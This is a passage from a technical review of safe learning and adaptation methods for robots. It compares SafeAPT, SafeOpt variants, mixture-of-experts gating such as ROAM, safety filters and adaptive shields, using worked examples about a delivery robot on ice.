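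They also removed parts of the method to measure how much each contributed. One version used the repertoire's safety scores without updating them from the trials. Another used a repertoire built under a single simulated condition. A third method, constrained Bayesian optimization, searched the policy's parameters directly, without a repertoire. The table gives the average number of violations per 20-trial run, over 15 runs.

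| Method | Asteroid lander | Reaching arm | Hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Without the learned safety model | 2.20 | 0.93 | 15.73 |
| Repertoire from a single condition | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.73 |
| No repertoire | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.27 |

In the hockey task, SafeAPT had one safety violation in 300 trials. Without the learned safety model, the arm broke the limit in almost four out of five trials, because the system kept optimizing for reward and could not correct the simulator's safety scores. Scoring policies by their worst condition was therefore not enough by itself to keep the arm within the limit.

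In the lander task, SafeAPT was cautious from the first trial. The lander hovered at about 200 metres because the model's predictions for policies that went lower were too uncertain. It then gradually descended to 100 metres.

The team repeated the hockey task on a real Kuka arm, with a whiteboard as the sliding surface and the target 10 cm from the safety boundary. Each method had eight runs of up to 15 trials.

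| Method | Best reward before any violation (maximum 1) | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.97 | 0 |
| Without the learned safety model | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| Repertoire from a single condition | 0.79 | 3.0 |
| No repertoire | 0.43 | 0.72 |

SafeAPT therefore had no violations in at most 120 real trials, which is encouraging but too few trials to show that the violation rate is very low. The search without a repertoire was the next safest but achieved less than half of SafeAPT's reward. A violation here meant only that a puck slid too far, and friction was the main unknown. A walking robot on ice can fail in more ways, and a fall in one trial can change the robot itself before the next.

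### When the prior or the kernel is wrong

The bound of 2.3% holds only if the safety model is right, which it may not be from the start. Unlike SafeOpt, SafeAPT does not require a strategy already proved safe on the real robot, so the safety of its first trial depends on the simulator and on the developers' estimate of the simulator's error. If the simulator gives normal walking a margin of 45 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, the lower bound is 25 and the gait passes. If the gait's true margin on this ice is 5 degrees, the first trial breaks the limit. Testing policies under many simulated conditions helps only if the real condition resembles one of them.

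The *kernel*, the formula for how similar two strategies are, can also be wrong. In the tilt example, it produced the correlation of 0.8. If the true correlation is 0.3, the correct prediction for normal walking after the trial is 26.5 degrees with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The lower bound is then about 7, so the gait should have failed the safety check. The robot calculates the chance of a violation as less than 0.1%, when it is about 4%.

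Such errors happen in practice. The 2026 review cites a team that reported safety violations caused by setting up its Gaussian process incorrectly. Many researchers fix the kernel's settings in advance, but the review notes that it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

Smoothness may also fail at the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose deviation from balance is multiplied by a constant at every step. The deviation dies away if the constant is slightly below 1 and grows exponentially if it is slightly above 1. Over the 1,000 actions of a 20-second walk, a factor of 0.99 would shrink a one-degree wobble to almost nothing, while a factor of 1.01 would multiply it by about 21,000. The robot would fall long before that, so two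 gaits that differ very little can have very different safety scores.

### The multiplier in theory and in practice

SafeOpt's guarantee does not hold for an arbitrary multiplier. The original theory sets it to

√(2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)),

where t is the number of the trial, γ measures how much the trials could reveal about the function, and B limits the function's size and jaggedness. More precisely, B limits the square of its norm in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, the family of functions associated with the kernel. With γ = 1 and δ = 5%, the multiplier at the tenth trial is at least 211. Almost no untried strategy could pass with a multiplier that large.

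Engineers therefore use 2 or 3 instead. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, object that this loses all the theoretical safety guarantees, and their numerical experiments show that the true function can leave the supposed bounds even in fairly easy cases. According to the 2026 review, such choices often invalidate the guarantees but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. SafeAPT's 2.3% does not depend on B because it is derived by treating the real scores as a random draw from the Gaussian process, but it is no more reliable than that assumption.

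Newer formulas give valid multipliers that are only slightly larger than the usual ones, but they still require a limit on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this limit from what they know about a machine. Tokmak and colleagues tested SafeOpt with guessed limits on a function with a norm of 5. With a limit of 1, SafeOpt made unsafe trials. With a limit of 25, it restricted its trials so much that it did not find the best value in the number available.

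### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Fiedler and colleagues base safety on the Lipschitz constant, L, alone. Their method, LoSBO, takes a measured score and subtracts the largest possible measurement error and L times the distance to the new strategy. If the result is above the limit, the new strategy is safe. The Gaussian process only helps to choose among safe strategies, so a bad kernel makes the search slower but not unsafe. An engineer still has to supply L and the largest measurement error, but can sometimes work out L from physics or a detailed simulation. For a foot that suddenly loses its grip, L may be so large that hardly any new strategy qualifies as safe.

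Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm during the search. Their 2025 method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the results so far and uses their norms to set a cautious upper limit on the true norm. In a check on 200 functions with known norms, the limit was too low for only two.

They then trained policies for six simulated machines, changed the conditions, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander, and let the method adjust the policies. It improved the reward in all six without breaking the safety limit, whereas SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm frequently broke it. All 30 trials were also safe on a real Furuta pendulum, which rotates an arm to keep a rod balanced upright. The guarantee assumes that the norms of the real function and the random ones come from the same probability distribution. The team acknowledges that nobody can ensure this in practice.

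Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, avoid using the norm. They draw random functions that fit the data and use the lowest and highest values at each strategy as the bounds. The functions can include sudden jumps, which might suit a gait that abruptly loses grip. But the team demonstrated jumps only on an artificial function and used a smooth kernel for the real pendulum.

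The pendulum completed 20 trials without a violation. The guarantee was much weaker than that result because it covered each trial separately and allowed a 10% risk of violation. If the trials were independent and each carried that risk, all 20 would be safe only 12% of the time. The settings of the 2025 method gave about an 89% chance that the whole series would be safe, so the newer method has more flexible assumptions but a weaker guarantee.

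Another approach adjusts the multiplier according to how many violations have occurred. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) builds on a 2024 method that keeps a running score Δ. Each violation raises Δ, and each safe trial lowers it slightly. The multiplier is about 0.7 when Δ is 0.5, about 2 when Δ is 0.95, and infinite when Δ reaches 1, so the search can then use only strategies already known to be safe. This keeps the share of unsafe trials at or below a chosen rate α even if the Gaussian process is wrong.

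However, the method corrects itself only after harm has happened, so it suits minor harms, such as a jolted parcel, better than severe ones, such as a destroyed robot. It also needs many trials. Its formula allows violations only if there are more than 1/α trials, so a robot with 20 trials and a 5% target (α = 0.05) could never relax its multiplier.

### When no candidate is safe to start with

SafeOpt and its successors all need a safe starting point. In the pendulum experiments, this was a controller that already worked. A robot on ice may not have one, because its normal walk may be unsafe there and it may have no evidence about any other behavior.

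SafeAPT can start from simulated scores, but all the candidates may still fail the cutoff. The published algorithm has no instruction for this case. Every ESI is then zero, so a program that just takes the maximum would run an arbitrary candidate that it had already rejected. Developers need to add a check like the one in the 2026 pendulum method, which ends the search if no suitable safe candidate remains.

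Avery and colleagues measure safety against an established policy instead of an absolute limit. A new strategy counts as safe if it scores at most a chosen amount ω below what the established policy would have scored in the same situation. The established policy meets this condition automatically, so the search always has a starting point. Nobody can observe that policy's score in a trial where the agent did something else, so the method calculates a cautious upper estimate from earlier data. If the mix of situations has changed, the method gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones.

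This makes sense in medicine, where the established policy is a treatment that doctors already accept. The paper's running example is a trial of a blood-pressure drug, but its experiments used a simulated chemical reaction and film ratings. The approach fits the robot less well. If normal walking causes falls on ice, a gait that causes just as many would count as safe. Reweighting also works only for differences the robot can observe, and it may not be able to observe friction.

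### Safe strategies that small steps cannot reach

A safe search can also end too early. Suppose steps of up to 18 cm are safe, steps of 19 to 25 cm make the parcel swing dangerously, and steps of 30 cm are safe again and much faster. If SafeOpt starts with short steps, it will never try the 30 cm ones, because it would have to test dangerous steps to gather evidence about them. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only the best *reachable* strategy. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, a 2026 paper on mobile networks, notes that a poor starting set combined with cautious settings can keep the search close to where it began.

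The same problem can arise without a dangerous range, because SafeOpt usually works on a grid of strategies and neighbouring ones may be too far apart. In the step-length example, SafeOpt could use a 10 cm gait with a lower bound of 30 degrees to certify a gait 5 cm away, but not one 10 cm away. A finer grid quickly becomes unmanageable, since ten values for each of eight settings give 100 million strategies. In simulated tests by Tokmak and colleagues, SafeOpt made no noticeable progress on two machines with six and eight settings because its grid was too coarse. Their method improved both by using separate, finer grids around the strategies it had already tried.

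A simulated repertoire can get the robot across a gap. SafeAPT predicts a safety score for every candidate in the repertoire, so it can approve 30 cm steps without any trials at 19 to 25 cm. The robot then relies on the simulator for the candidates it has the least real evidence about. Kaushik and colleagues suggest using SafeAPT to find a good stored policy, then using SafeOpt to refine that policy's parameters in small steps, with the policy as the seed.

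## Combining several strategies in one policy

A robot that uses one strategy for a whole delivery may do badly if the ground changes. It might need to walk normally on gritted pavement, take short steps on ice and crouch when the parcel slides. A mixture-of-experts policy contains several specialist policies and a *gate*, which sets how much weight each specialist gets in the current situation. *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues in 1991 and 1994.

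### Three ways to use the gate

With K specialists, the policy's action for observation o is

π(o) = w₁(o) π₁(o) + w₂(o) π₂(o) + … + w_K(o) π_K(o),

where π_k(o) is the action of specialist k and w_k(o) is its weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The gate is usually a neural network that gives each specialist a score g_k, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into weights:

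w_k = exp(g_k) / (exp(g₁) + … + exp(g_K)).

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. A specialist that scores 1 point more than another gets 2.7 times the other's weight, and one that scores 5 points more gets 148 times.

The robot can average the specialists' actions, as in the first formula. *CMoE* (2026) does this for a humanoid robot. *RPG* (2026), which covers humanoid fighting, gives each specialist separate weights for the upper and lower body, so the arms and legs can follow different specialists. The robot can also treat the weights as probabilities and sample one specialist at every step, or choose one and keep it for a period, such as two seconds. If that period is a whole episode, the robot is choosing between complete strategies, as repertoire methods do. Developers can also use the first formula to blend a trusted policy with an untested one.

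Specialists seem to help most when conditions require very different movements. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) compared a mixture of specialists with a single policy in simulation. The two did about equally well with all legs working, but the mixture earned higher rewards when a leg failed.

*Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors* (Ly, Le and colleagues, 2026) provides less clear evidence. Its simulated humanoid has five specialists, for rough ground, stairs up, stairs down, gaps and hurdles, and completed an 85-metre course in 18 of 20 attempts. A version without the mixture of specialists always failed on the stairs and the hurdles, but it also lacked the team's method for refining foot placement, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the mixture. On the kinds of terrain used in training, one specialist did as well as five.

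### Averaging two safe actions

Suppose there is a bollard straight ahead of the delivery robot. To pass it, one specialist turns 30 degrees left and another turns 30 degrees right. Either turn would get the robot past, but averaging them with equal weights gives a turn of zero degrees, and the robot walks into the bollard.

Unequal weights do not necessarily help. If the left specialist has weight w, the average turn is 60w − 30 degrees to the left. If the robot must turn at least 20 degrees to clear the bollard, it gets past only when w is at least 5/6 or at most 1/6. A gate that gives the left specialist a weight of 0.8 turns the robot only 18 degrees, so it hits the bollard.

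Averaging actions is safe if the set of safe actions is convex, meaning that every action between two safe actions is also safe. This is often true of walking speeds but not of routes around an obstacle. Similarly, if one specialist lifts a foot while another presses it down, the average may leave the foot dragging.

### Switching too quickly

Sampling one specialist at every step avoids averaging their actions, but their effects can still cancel out over the robot's path. Suppose the robot walks at 1 m/s, makes 50 choices a second and can turn instantly. Each choice then moves it about 1 cm to the left or right. If each specialist keeps a weight of one half, most of these movements cancel over the 2 metres to the bollard. The robot typically ends up only about 10 cm from its original line, which may not be enough to avoid the bollard.

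Rapid switching also puts each specialist in states it would not have reached by itself. For example, a specialist in short steps may never have started a step from halfway into a crouch.

Ly and colleagues tested this by replacing the gate's choice with a random specialist at every step, which switched specialists about 40 times a second. The humanoid lost 61.1% of its return, whereas always using the gate's top choice caused no loss. The random specialist was usually wrong for the terrain and also changed constantly, and both problems contributed to the loss. Keeping one random specialist for each episode would have separated them, but the team did not run that test.

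Committing to a specialist for longer prevents this, but it slows the response to a real change. A robot that commits to normal walking for two seconds may fall on ice before it can switch. As a compromise, developers can let the robot switch early only if another specialist leads by a clear margin. *Abstracting Robot Manipulation Skills via Mixture-of-Experts Diffusion Policies* (2026) uses "sticky" gate weights, which tend to persist from one step to the next. *RPG* instead trains its gate to produce smooth, stable motor forces while the specialists stay fixed.

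### Mixture-of-experts layers in language models

Large language models often contain mixture-of-experts layers, which are a different thing. An expert in such a layer is a block of the network, and a router selects a few blocks for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The blocks pass numbers to the next layer, and none could answer a question alone. The main attraction is efficiency. Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* that only some of the model's parameters are active for each input, so the model can grow without a proportionate increase in computation.

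*Quadruped Agile Locomotion* (2026) built such layers into a single vision-based policy for a Unitree Go2 robot, which crossed obstacles in a skate park. Many experts contribute to climbing a single obstacle, so none corresponds to a strategy that developers could test or remove. In a mixture of complete policies, by contrast, each specialist can run alone, so developers can measure its safety score before they let the gate use it.

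### An early gate based on predictions

A gate needs some evidence about which specialist suits the situation. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *Contextual Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Domains via Deep Mixtures-of-Experts*, used predictions of what would happen next. Each specialist came from a source task and had a model of that task's dynamics, P_i. The gate learned weights that made the combined prediction,

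w₁(s) P₁(s′ | s, a) + … + w_K(s) P_K(s′ | s, a),

fit the movements the agent observed in its new task.

When the robot slips, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the models that predicted a slip, as in Bayesian Policy Reuse. Training then moves the gate towards the new weights for similar states. Unlike in Bayesian Policy Reuse, these weights depend on the state, so the robot can rely on the dry-ground specialist in the middle of the pavement and on the ice specialist near the gutter.

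Gimelfarb and colleagues tested two ways of using the gate in a cart-balancing task with slippery and rough patches, a simulated lunar landing, and a maze with four rooms where each source model was correct in only one room. One version sampled a specialist at each step and followed it part of the time. The other let the agent choose its own actions but gave it extra reward for actions that the weighted specialists recommended. The reward version beat every comparison method in all three tasks. In the landing task, but not in the other two, the sampling version beat an earlier method that also took account of the current state.

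### ROAM: choosing by value at every step

*Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2023) presents Robust Autonomous Modulation (ROAM), a method designed for a robot that must finish its task in a single run, with nobody to carry it back to the start.

ROAM does not need a separate gate network because it uses the specialists' *value functions*. The value V_i(s) is the return that specialist i can expect from state s. These values are often too high in states that a specialist rarely met in training, so an unsuitable specialist can look like the best choice. ROAM corrects for this before release:

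1. Train each specialist separately, and keep its policy, its value function and the data it collected.
2. Retrain the value functions so that they still predict returns but also identify which specialist's data each state came from.
3. After release, calculate every specialist's value for the current state.
4. Sample a specialist with probability exp(V_i) / Σ exp(V_k), and carry out one action from it.
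5. Optionally, use the result to train that specialist further. Then return to step 3.

The loss in step 2 is

(1 − β) × (error in predicting returns) + β × (classification loss),

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. For a state s from specialist j's data, the classification loss is

−log [ exp(V_j(s)) / Σ exp(V_k(s)) ].

For example, suppose a state comes from a limping specialist's data, but the values are 12 for normal walking and 10 for limping. The softmax gives limping a probability of 0.12, so the loss is about 2.1. Training raises the value of limping and lowers that of walking. If the values become 10 for limping and 7 for walking, the probability of limping rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to about 0.05.

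In a test with stiff joints, the retraining left the specialists' average value in their own states at about 779 but lowered their average value in other specialists' states from 746 to 543. In a test with slippery feet, the average value in other specialists' states fell much less, from 1,218 to 1,193.

### ROAM in simulation and on a real robot

In the stiff-joint test, a simulated Unitree Go1 robot had nine specialists, each trained with a different joint frozen. It had to walk 10 metres while the frozen joint changed every 100 steps, always to a joint that no specialist had trained for. In the slippery-feet test, it had four specialists, each trained with one slippery foot, and the friction was lower than in any of their training. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, with a limit of 10,000.

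| Method | Slippery feet | Stiff joints |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of one policy | 8,089 | 3,797 |
| ROAM, choosing specialists only | 1,268 | 1,565 |
| ROAM, with further training | 1,018 | 1,199 |

Most of the gain came from choosing well among existing specialists, which is useful for safety because developers can test those specialists beforehand. But the exact figures are uncertain, since another set of stiff-joint runs with the same β averaged 628 steps instead of 1,199.

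Chen and colleagues then tested a real Go1 with five specialists, one for normal walking and four trained with a frozen joint in one leg. None had trained with luggage or roller skates. The table gives the average time and the average number of falls or readjustments per run.

| Task | Normal walking | Separate classifier as gate | ROAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling 6.2 kg of luggage | 45.3 s, 2.3 falls | 42.7 s, 3 falls | 25.7 s, 0.7 falls |
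| Pulling a changing load | 32 s, 1 fall | 28.3 s, 1.3 falls | 24.3 s, 0.3 falls |
| Roller skates on the front feet | Did not finish | 62.3 s, 2.7 falls | 27.3 s, 1 fall |

When one leg was pulling luggage, ROAM often chose the specialist trained with a frozen joint in that leg, because that specialist relied on the other three legs. The specialist was useful here even though its developers had not planned for this problem.

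These results are promising, but each method had only three runs per task. They also imply about six falls or readjustments in ROAM's nine runs. ROAM counts falls but does not limit them, and that many would be too many for a robot carrying glassware.

ROAM switched specialists in about 12% of steps in simulation, or about 2.4 times a second. Chen and colleagues looked for a link between frequent switching and slow progress and found none. But they compared only four values of β in each test, and β also changes how well ROAM chooses specialists, so the result doesn't establish that rapid switching is harmless. The setting that switched most was by far the slowest with slippery feet, while the setting that switched least was the slowest with stiff joints.

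### What ROAM's theorem assumes

ROAM's theorem covers a state that is unfamiliar to specialist i but familiar to specialist j. If β is large enough, retraining gives specialist i a value no higher than specialist j's. Chen and colleagues conclude that the chosen specialist should then be at least as suitable as the most familiar one.

The proof assumes a separate value for every state, no errors from limited data or the neural network, and training that has fully converged. It also assumes that at least one specialist has encountered the state in training, so the theorem does not apply on a surface that is new to all of them.

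Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ROAM may also choose the wrong specialist if that specialist is both more familiar with a state and rated more highly. Clear ice could cause this because, until a foot slips, the robot's readings look like those from dry pavement, the surface most familiar to the normal-walking specialist.

### Local Expert Growth: adding a correction for each shift

ROAM works with a fixed set of specialists. Zhao's method, Local Expert Growth, adds a new one for each kind of shift the agent learns to handle. The new specialist does not replace the base controller. It adds a correction to the controller's action:

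final action = base action + correction for the recognized shift.

A fixed image encoder turns the last few camera frames into a list of numbers. The gate compares this list with the average list for normal conditions and for each known shift, then picks the closest. If normal conditions are closest, the agent uses the base action unchanged. Because the base controller stays fixed, learning to handle a heavy load cannot erase its ability to walk normally.

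Each specialist learns from pairs of actions in the shifted environment, one from a more successful stretch of behaviour and one from a less successful one. Training moves the corrected action towards the better action and away from the worse one. The specialists brought no reliable improvement when the pairs contrasted only weakly.

With strongly contrasting pairs, the simulated walker's return rose by 5.25 points when its torso was three times as heavy and by 5.95 when it was five times as heavy. In a second set of 30 runs without retraining, the gains were 6.91 and 8.08. All four gains were statistically significant, but the starting return was only about 26. In normal conditions, the average return changed by +4.68 and −3.64, and neither change was statistically significant. Directly retraining the base controller reduced the return in normal conditions by 20.1 and 49.7 points.

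With the heaviest torso, the gains were largest in the worst runs, where the 10th-percentile return rose by 11.3 and 13.2 points. Improving these runs matters more for safety than raising the average, but Zhao measured return rather than falls or damage.

The gate seems to help mainly by leaving normal behaviour alone. Choosing corrections at random gave surprisingly competitive results under the heavy torso. Choosing "normal" also limited the damage when the agent met shifts it had no specialist for. In a low-friction test, the gate applied a correction only 1.1% of the time and the walker lost 8.1 points, compared with 23.2 when the gate had to apply a correction at every step.

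The method does not work for every shift. A specialist trained for weakened motors lowered the return by 17.05 points from a baseline of about 65, although the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Zhao attributes the failure to the base controller's erratic results with weak motors, which made it hard to tell good actions from lucky ones. Developers must also list the shifts in advance, so the agent cannot add a specialist for a problem nobody has identified.

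### Adding capacity under severe shift

In *Dynamic Mixture of Experts Against Severe Distribution Shifts*, Kim (2025) adds experts to a network's layers instead of complete policies. The aim is to preserve *plasticity*, the network's ability to keep learning, which tends to decline during training.

Kim first trained image classifiers on a dataset that grew in ten stages. Networks that gained two or four small experts at each stage kept almost all their initial training accuracy. Networks enlarged in other ways, and a network that had its full size from the start, lost accuracy steadily.

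The second test used Craftax, an open-world game whose stages differ in appearance and tasks. An agent that began with one expert per layer and gained a second one halfway through did better than agents that had full capacity from the start. When the agent entered a dungeon, its router quickly shifted weight to the new expert. This is encouraging evidence that new capacity can specialize without stage labels, but it comes from only three runs.

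The method is poorly suited to a robot learning on a pavement. Kim added the second expert after 500 million steps, which would take a robot about 116 days at 50 actions a second. Kim also added it on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything had changed, and deliberately did not address the problem of forgetting old skills.

### When the gate is confidently wrong

Good specialists do not help if the gate selects the wrong one. The gate learns from the same limited experience as the specialists, so a shift can cause errors in the gate too. Softmax weights, like the beliefs in Bayesian Policy Reuse, add up to 1 even when no specialist suits the situation, so a gate may give 99% of the weight to the normal walking specialist on an unfamiliar surface.

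The gate in Ly and colleagues' humanoid identified the terrain correctly 97.1% of the time on data held back from training. If it chose afresh 50 times a second, it would make about 1.5 wrong choices a second on average. Discarding the 10% of decisions in which the gate was least confident raised accuracy only to 97.2%, so its confidence was little help in finding the errors.

Those figures are for terrain types the gate was trained on. The gate uses a map of ground height, so it can't distinguish ice from dry pavement of the same shape. Training also didn't prepare the specialists for the gate's mistakes, because the team always used the correct specialist.

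A gate trained without terrain labels can also fail by giving the specialists nearly equal weights, which steers the robot into the bollard. This happened with all four such gates that Ly and colleagues tried. *CMoE* reports a remedy, but it did not work when Ly and colleagues rebuilt it for their task. One version of their own gate also moves from choosing one specialist towards averaging when repeated estimates differ. That may smooth a change between similar gaits, but it is risky if the specialists would turn in different directions.

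Developers can also reduce the harm from choosing the wrong specialist by making sure every specialist performs acceptably outside its own area. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) does something similar for language models. It tests the models by sending each token to experts that the router ranked in the middle instead of at the top. Its training method reduced the worst expert's loss by 2.05% and left the average almost unchanged. This gain is modest and may not carry over to walking.

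### What better calibration repairs

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right in 70% of the cases where its confidence is 70%. Wong and colleagues studied whether a mixture stays calibrated when the mix of inputs changes.

If the gate sends each input to a single expert, calibrating each expert on the inputs it receives is enough to keep the whole policy calibrated under many shifts. Suppose one expert handles dry ground and another handles ice. More icy days change how often each expert is used, but not how reliable its confidence is. The guarantee fails if the relation between confidence and outcomes changes within one expert's inputs, as it would if the gate began sending icy pavements to the dry-ground expert.

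Averaging the experts' predictions is more fragile. Suppose two combinations of weights and predictions both produce 70% confidence, but the model is right 90% of the time with the first and 50% with the second. If the two combinations are equally common in training, the model is right 70% of the time and looks calibrated. If the second later makes up 80% of cases, accuracy falls to 58% while reported confidence stays at 70%, even though no expert has become less reliable.

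Wong and colleagues' fix, Robust MoE, gives more training weight to examples on which the whole mixture does badly. A variant, Robust Filtered, does this only for examples where the routing seems to matter. The table gives results for an image-recognition test, including a subset of images on which people often disagreed. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy, all images | Calibration error, all images | Accuracy, ambiguous images | Calibration error, ambiguous images |
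|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 92.0% | 0.055 | 63.7% | 0.281 |
| Each expert calibrated separately | 92.0% | 0.049 | 63.7% | 0.262 |
| Robust MoE | 90.4% | 0.090 | 61.2% | 0.074 |
| Robust Filtered | 91.0% | 0.013 | 62.4% | 0.122 |

Calibrating each expert separately barely helped with the ambiguous images. Robust MoE helped most with them, but over all images it lowered accuracy and made confidence less reliable. In a test on toxic comments, Robust MoE cut the error for comments that mentioned demographic groups from 0.108 to 0.037 without lowering accuracy. Accuracy fell much further in one test on unfamiliar art styles, from 76.7% to 69.2%.

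The repair makes the mixture's final confidence more trustworthy but does not improve the gate's choice of expert. It was tested on image and text classifiers with four experts, not on robots. *Variational Routing* (2026) works on the gate itself, inside language models. It reduced one model's calibration error from 0.252 to 0.015, but on familiar kinds of input. For a robot, well-calibrated confidence would be useful mainly as a signal to slow down or stop.

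### Adding a safety limit to a mixture

ROAM, Local Expert Growth, Kim's method and the 2020 transfer method have no safety constraint, such as a safety limit for each trial or a cost budget for each episode. ROAM's walking reward favours an upright body, but a policy trained on such a reward can still accept some risk of falling to gain speed. Local Expert Growth protects average performance in normal conditions but does not limit harm in new ones. Wong and colleagues' training method addresses the accuracy of confidence and does not limit actions.

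Developers could apply SafeAPT's cutoff to the specialists before the gate chooses. Suppose the gate gives weights of 0.5 to normal walking, 0.3 to short steps and 0.2 to crouching, but the lower confidence bound for normal walking is below the safety limit. Removing normal walking and rescaling the other weights gives 0.6 for short steps and 0.4 for crouching.

This check covers each specialist only when it runs alone. As the bollard example shows, two specialists that both pass can still combine into an unsafe action, and switching between them can leave the robot in a posture that is new to both. Committing to one approved specialist at a time, and checking the final action as well, is therefore safer. If no specialist passes, rescaling is impossible, and the robot needs a separate fallback policy.

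## Guarding each action while the agent adapts

A strategy can pass every check before a trial and still produce a dangerous action during it. Short steps might keep the delivery robot upright on an icy pavement but carry it towards the kerb at a bend. Guards that check the robot's actions as it moves can catch this.

A *safety filter* in the narrow sense changes an unsafe action as little as possible, for example by cutting a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s to 1 m/s. A *shield* predicts the outcome of each of several actions and blocks those with unsafe outcomes. A *fallback policy* takes full control of the robot and may, for example, lower it to the ground. Researchers use these names loosely, and some systems combine the methods.

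### One step of a safety filter

Many filters rely on a *control barrier function*, B(x), which gives each state x a number. The number is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. An action passes only if

B(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) B(x_t),

where η is between 0 and 1. The robot may therefore use up at most a fraction η of its remaining safety in one step. If B starts at or above zero and the condition holds at every step, B never falls below zero.

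Because the filter has to predict the next state, developers add a margin ε for prediction errors. At each step, the filter finds the action a that

minimizes ‖a − π(x)‖ subject to B(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − η) B(x) + ε,

where π(x) is the policy's own action.

For example, a robot is 0.50 m from the road and makes 10 decisions a second, and B is its distance from the road. If η is 0.2 and there is no margin, the robot must still be at least 0.40 m away after the next step. The policy commands 1.5 m/s towards the road, which would bring the robot to 0.35 m. The filter therefore lowers the speed to 1 m/s, the fastest speed that meets the limit. With a margin of 0.03 m, the robot would have to stay at least 0.43 m away, so the filter would lower the speed to 0.7 m/s.

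Without the margin, the next step starts at 0.40 m, and the filter allows only 0.8 m/s. The robot keeps slowing down and never reaches the road, as long as it moves the way the filter predicts. A larger η lets the robot approach faster. At η = 0.3, the filter would have allowed the original command.

### SafeDPA and its test on a small car

Xiao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, built a filter whose predictions change with the robot's surroundings. Their method, SafeDPA, predicts the next state as

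f(x, z) + g(x, z) a,

where z is a short list of numbers that summarizes conditions such as drag. As in RMA, a small network estimates z from the latest states and actions. In the kerb example, f would be 0.50, g would be −0.1 and a would be the speed. The prediction is linear in the action, so a computer can find the closest safe action quickly.

The team trained the policy, the dynamics model and the network that estimates z in simulation. They then corrected the model and the network using about 0.1% as much real data as simulated data. The safety guarantee requires ε to exceed the largest possible error in the predicted value of B. Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating ε from the real data but acknowledge that exact error bounds are hard to find.

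In the main real-world test, a one-tenth-scale car had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, either with nothing attached or while dragging a cardboard box or a chair. The real-world training data came only from driving in circles with nothing attached. The table gives the safety rates, where 1 is best. RMA-P is RMA trained with a penalty for collisions.

| Method | Car alone | Dragging a box | Dragging a chair |
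|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SafeDPA without real data | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| RMA-P | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Xiao and colleagues claim a 300% increase in safety rate, but the average in their table rises from 0.33 for RMA-P to 0.88 for SafeDPA, an increase of about 165%. That is still a large improvement, although they do not report how many runs produced these rates. In the runs with the chair, SafeDPA reached the goal 80% of the time and RMA-P always reached it, so the added safety may have reduced performance somewhat.

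A safety rate of 0.75 is poor for a method with a safety guarantee, especially when nothing was attached to the car. The most likely explanation is that the real prediction errors sometimes exceeded the margin.

### A shield that estimates the new dynamics

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use a *function encoder* to work out how the dynamics have changed. Before release, developers train a fixed set of networks, g₁ to g_k, each of which predicts one pattern of movement. The agent predicts its next state as a weighted sum,

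b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a),

and chooses the weights b that best fit its recent transitions.

For example, one network might predict that a certain command moves the agent 10 cm forward, and another might predict 4 cm of sideways slip. Weights of 1 and 0 would suit dry ground. After a few slips, the best-fitting weights might be 0.6 and 0.9, which predict 6 cm of forward movement and 3.6 cm of sideways slip. To find these weights, the agent only has to solve a small system of equations, without retraining any network.

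The shield uses these predictions as follows:

1. If the robot is so far from every hazard that no single action could reach one, let the policy act unchecked.
2. Otherwise, sample several actions from the policy and predict the next state for each.
3. Score each action by its predicted distance from the nearest hazard, minus an allowance for prediction error.
4. Pick at random from the best actions with positive scores. If no score is positive, run the action with the highest score.

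When the safety measure is a plain distance, the shield subtracts an allowance of 2Γ from each action's predicted clearance. A method called adaptive conformal prediction adjusts Γ so that only about 2% of prediction errors exceed it. For example, three actions with predicted clearances of 50, 35 and 25 cm score 30, 15 and 5 when Γ is 10 cm, so all three pass. If ice raises Γ to 20 cm, only the first passes. At 30 cm none passes, but the shield still runs the first action, which scores −10, so it cannot replace a fallback policy.

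Its theoretical bound reflects the same weakness. If δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds Γ, the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ρ(1 − δ),

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is zero if a safe action is available at every step. With δ at 2%, the bound still allows 20 violations in 1,000 steps even when ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.1, it allows about 118.

Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks, varying gravity, friction, mass and two other properties. In the final tests, they used values beyond the training range and added obstacles. They combined the shield with a training method that steers the policy away from actions with high long-term costs. This combination gave a consistently good balance of reward and safety, even though the competing methods received the true physical values and theirs had to infer them.

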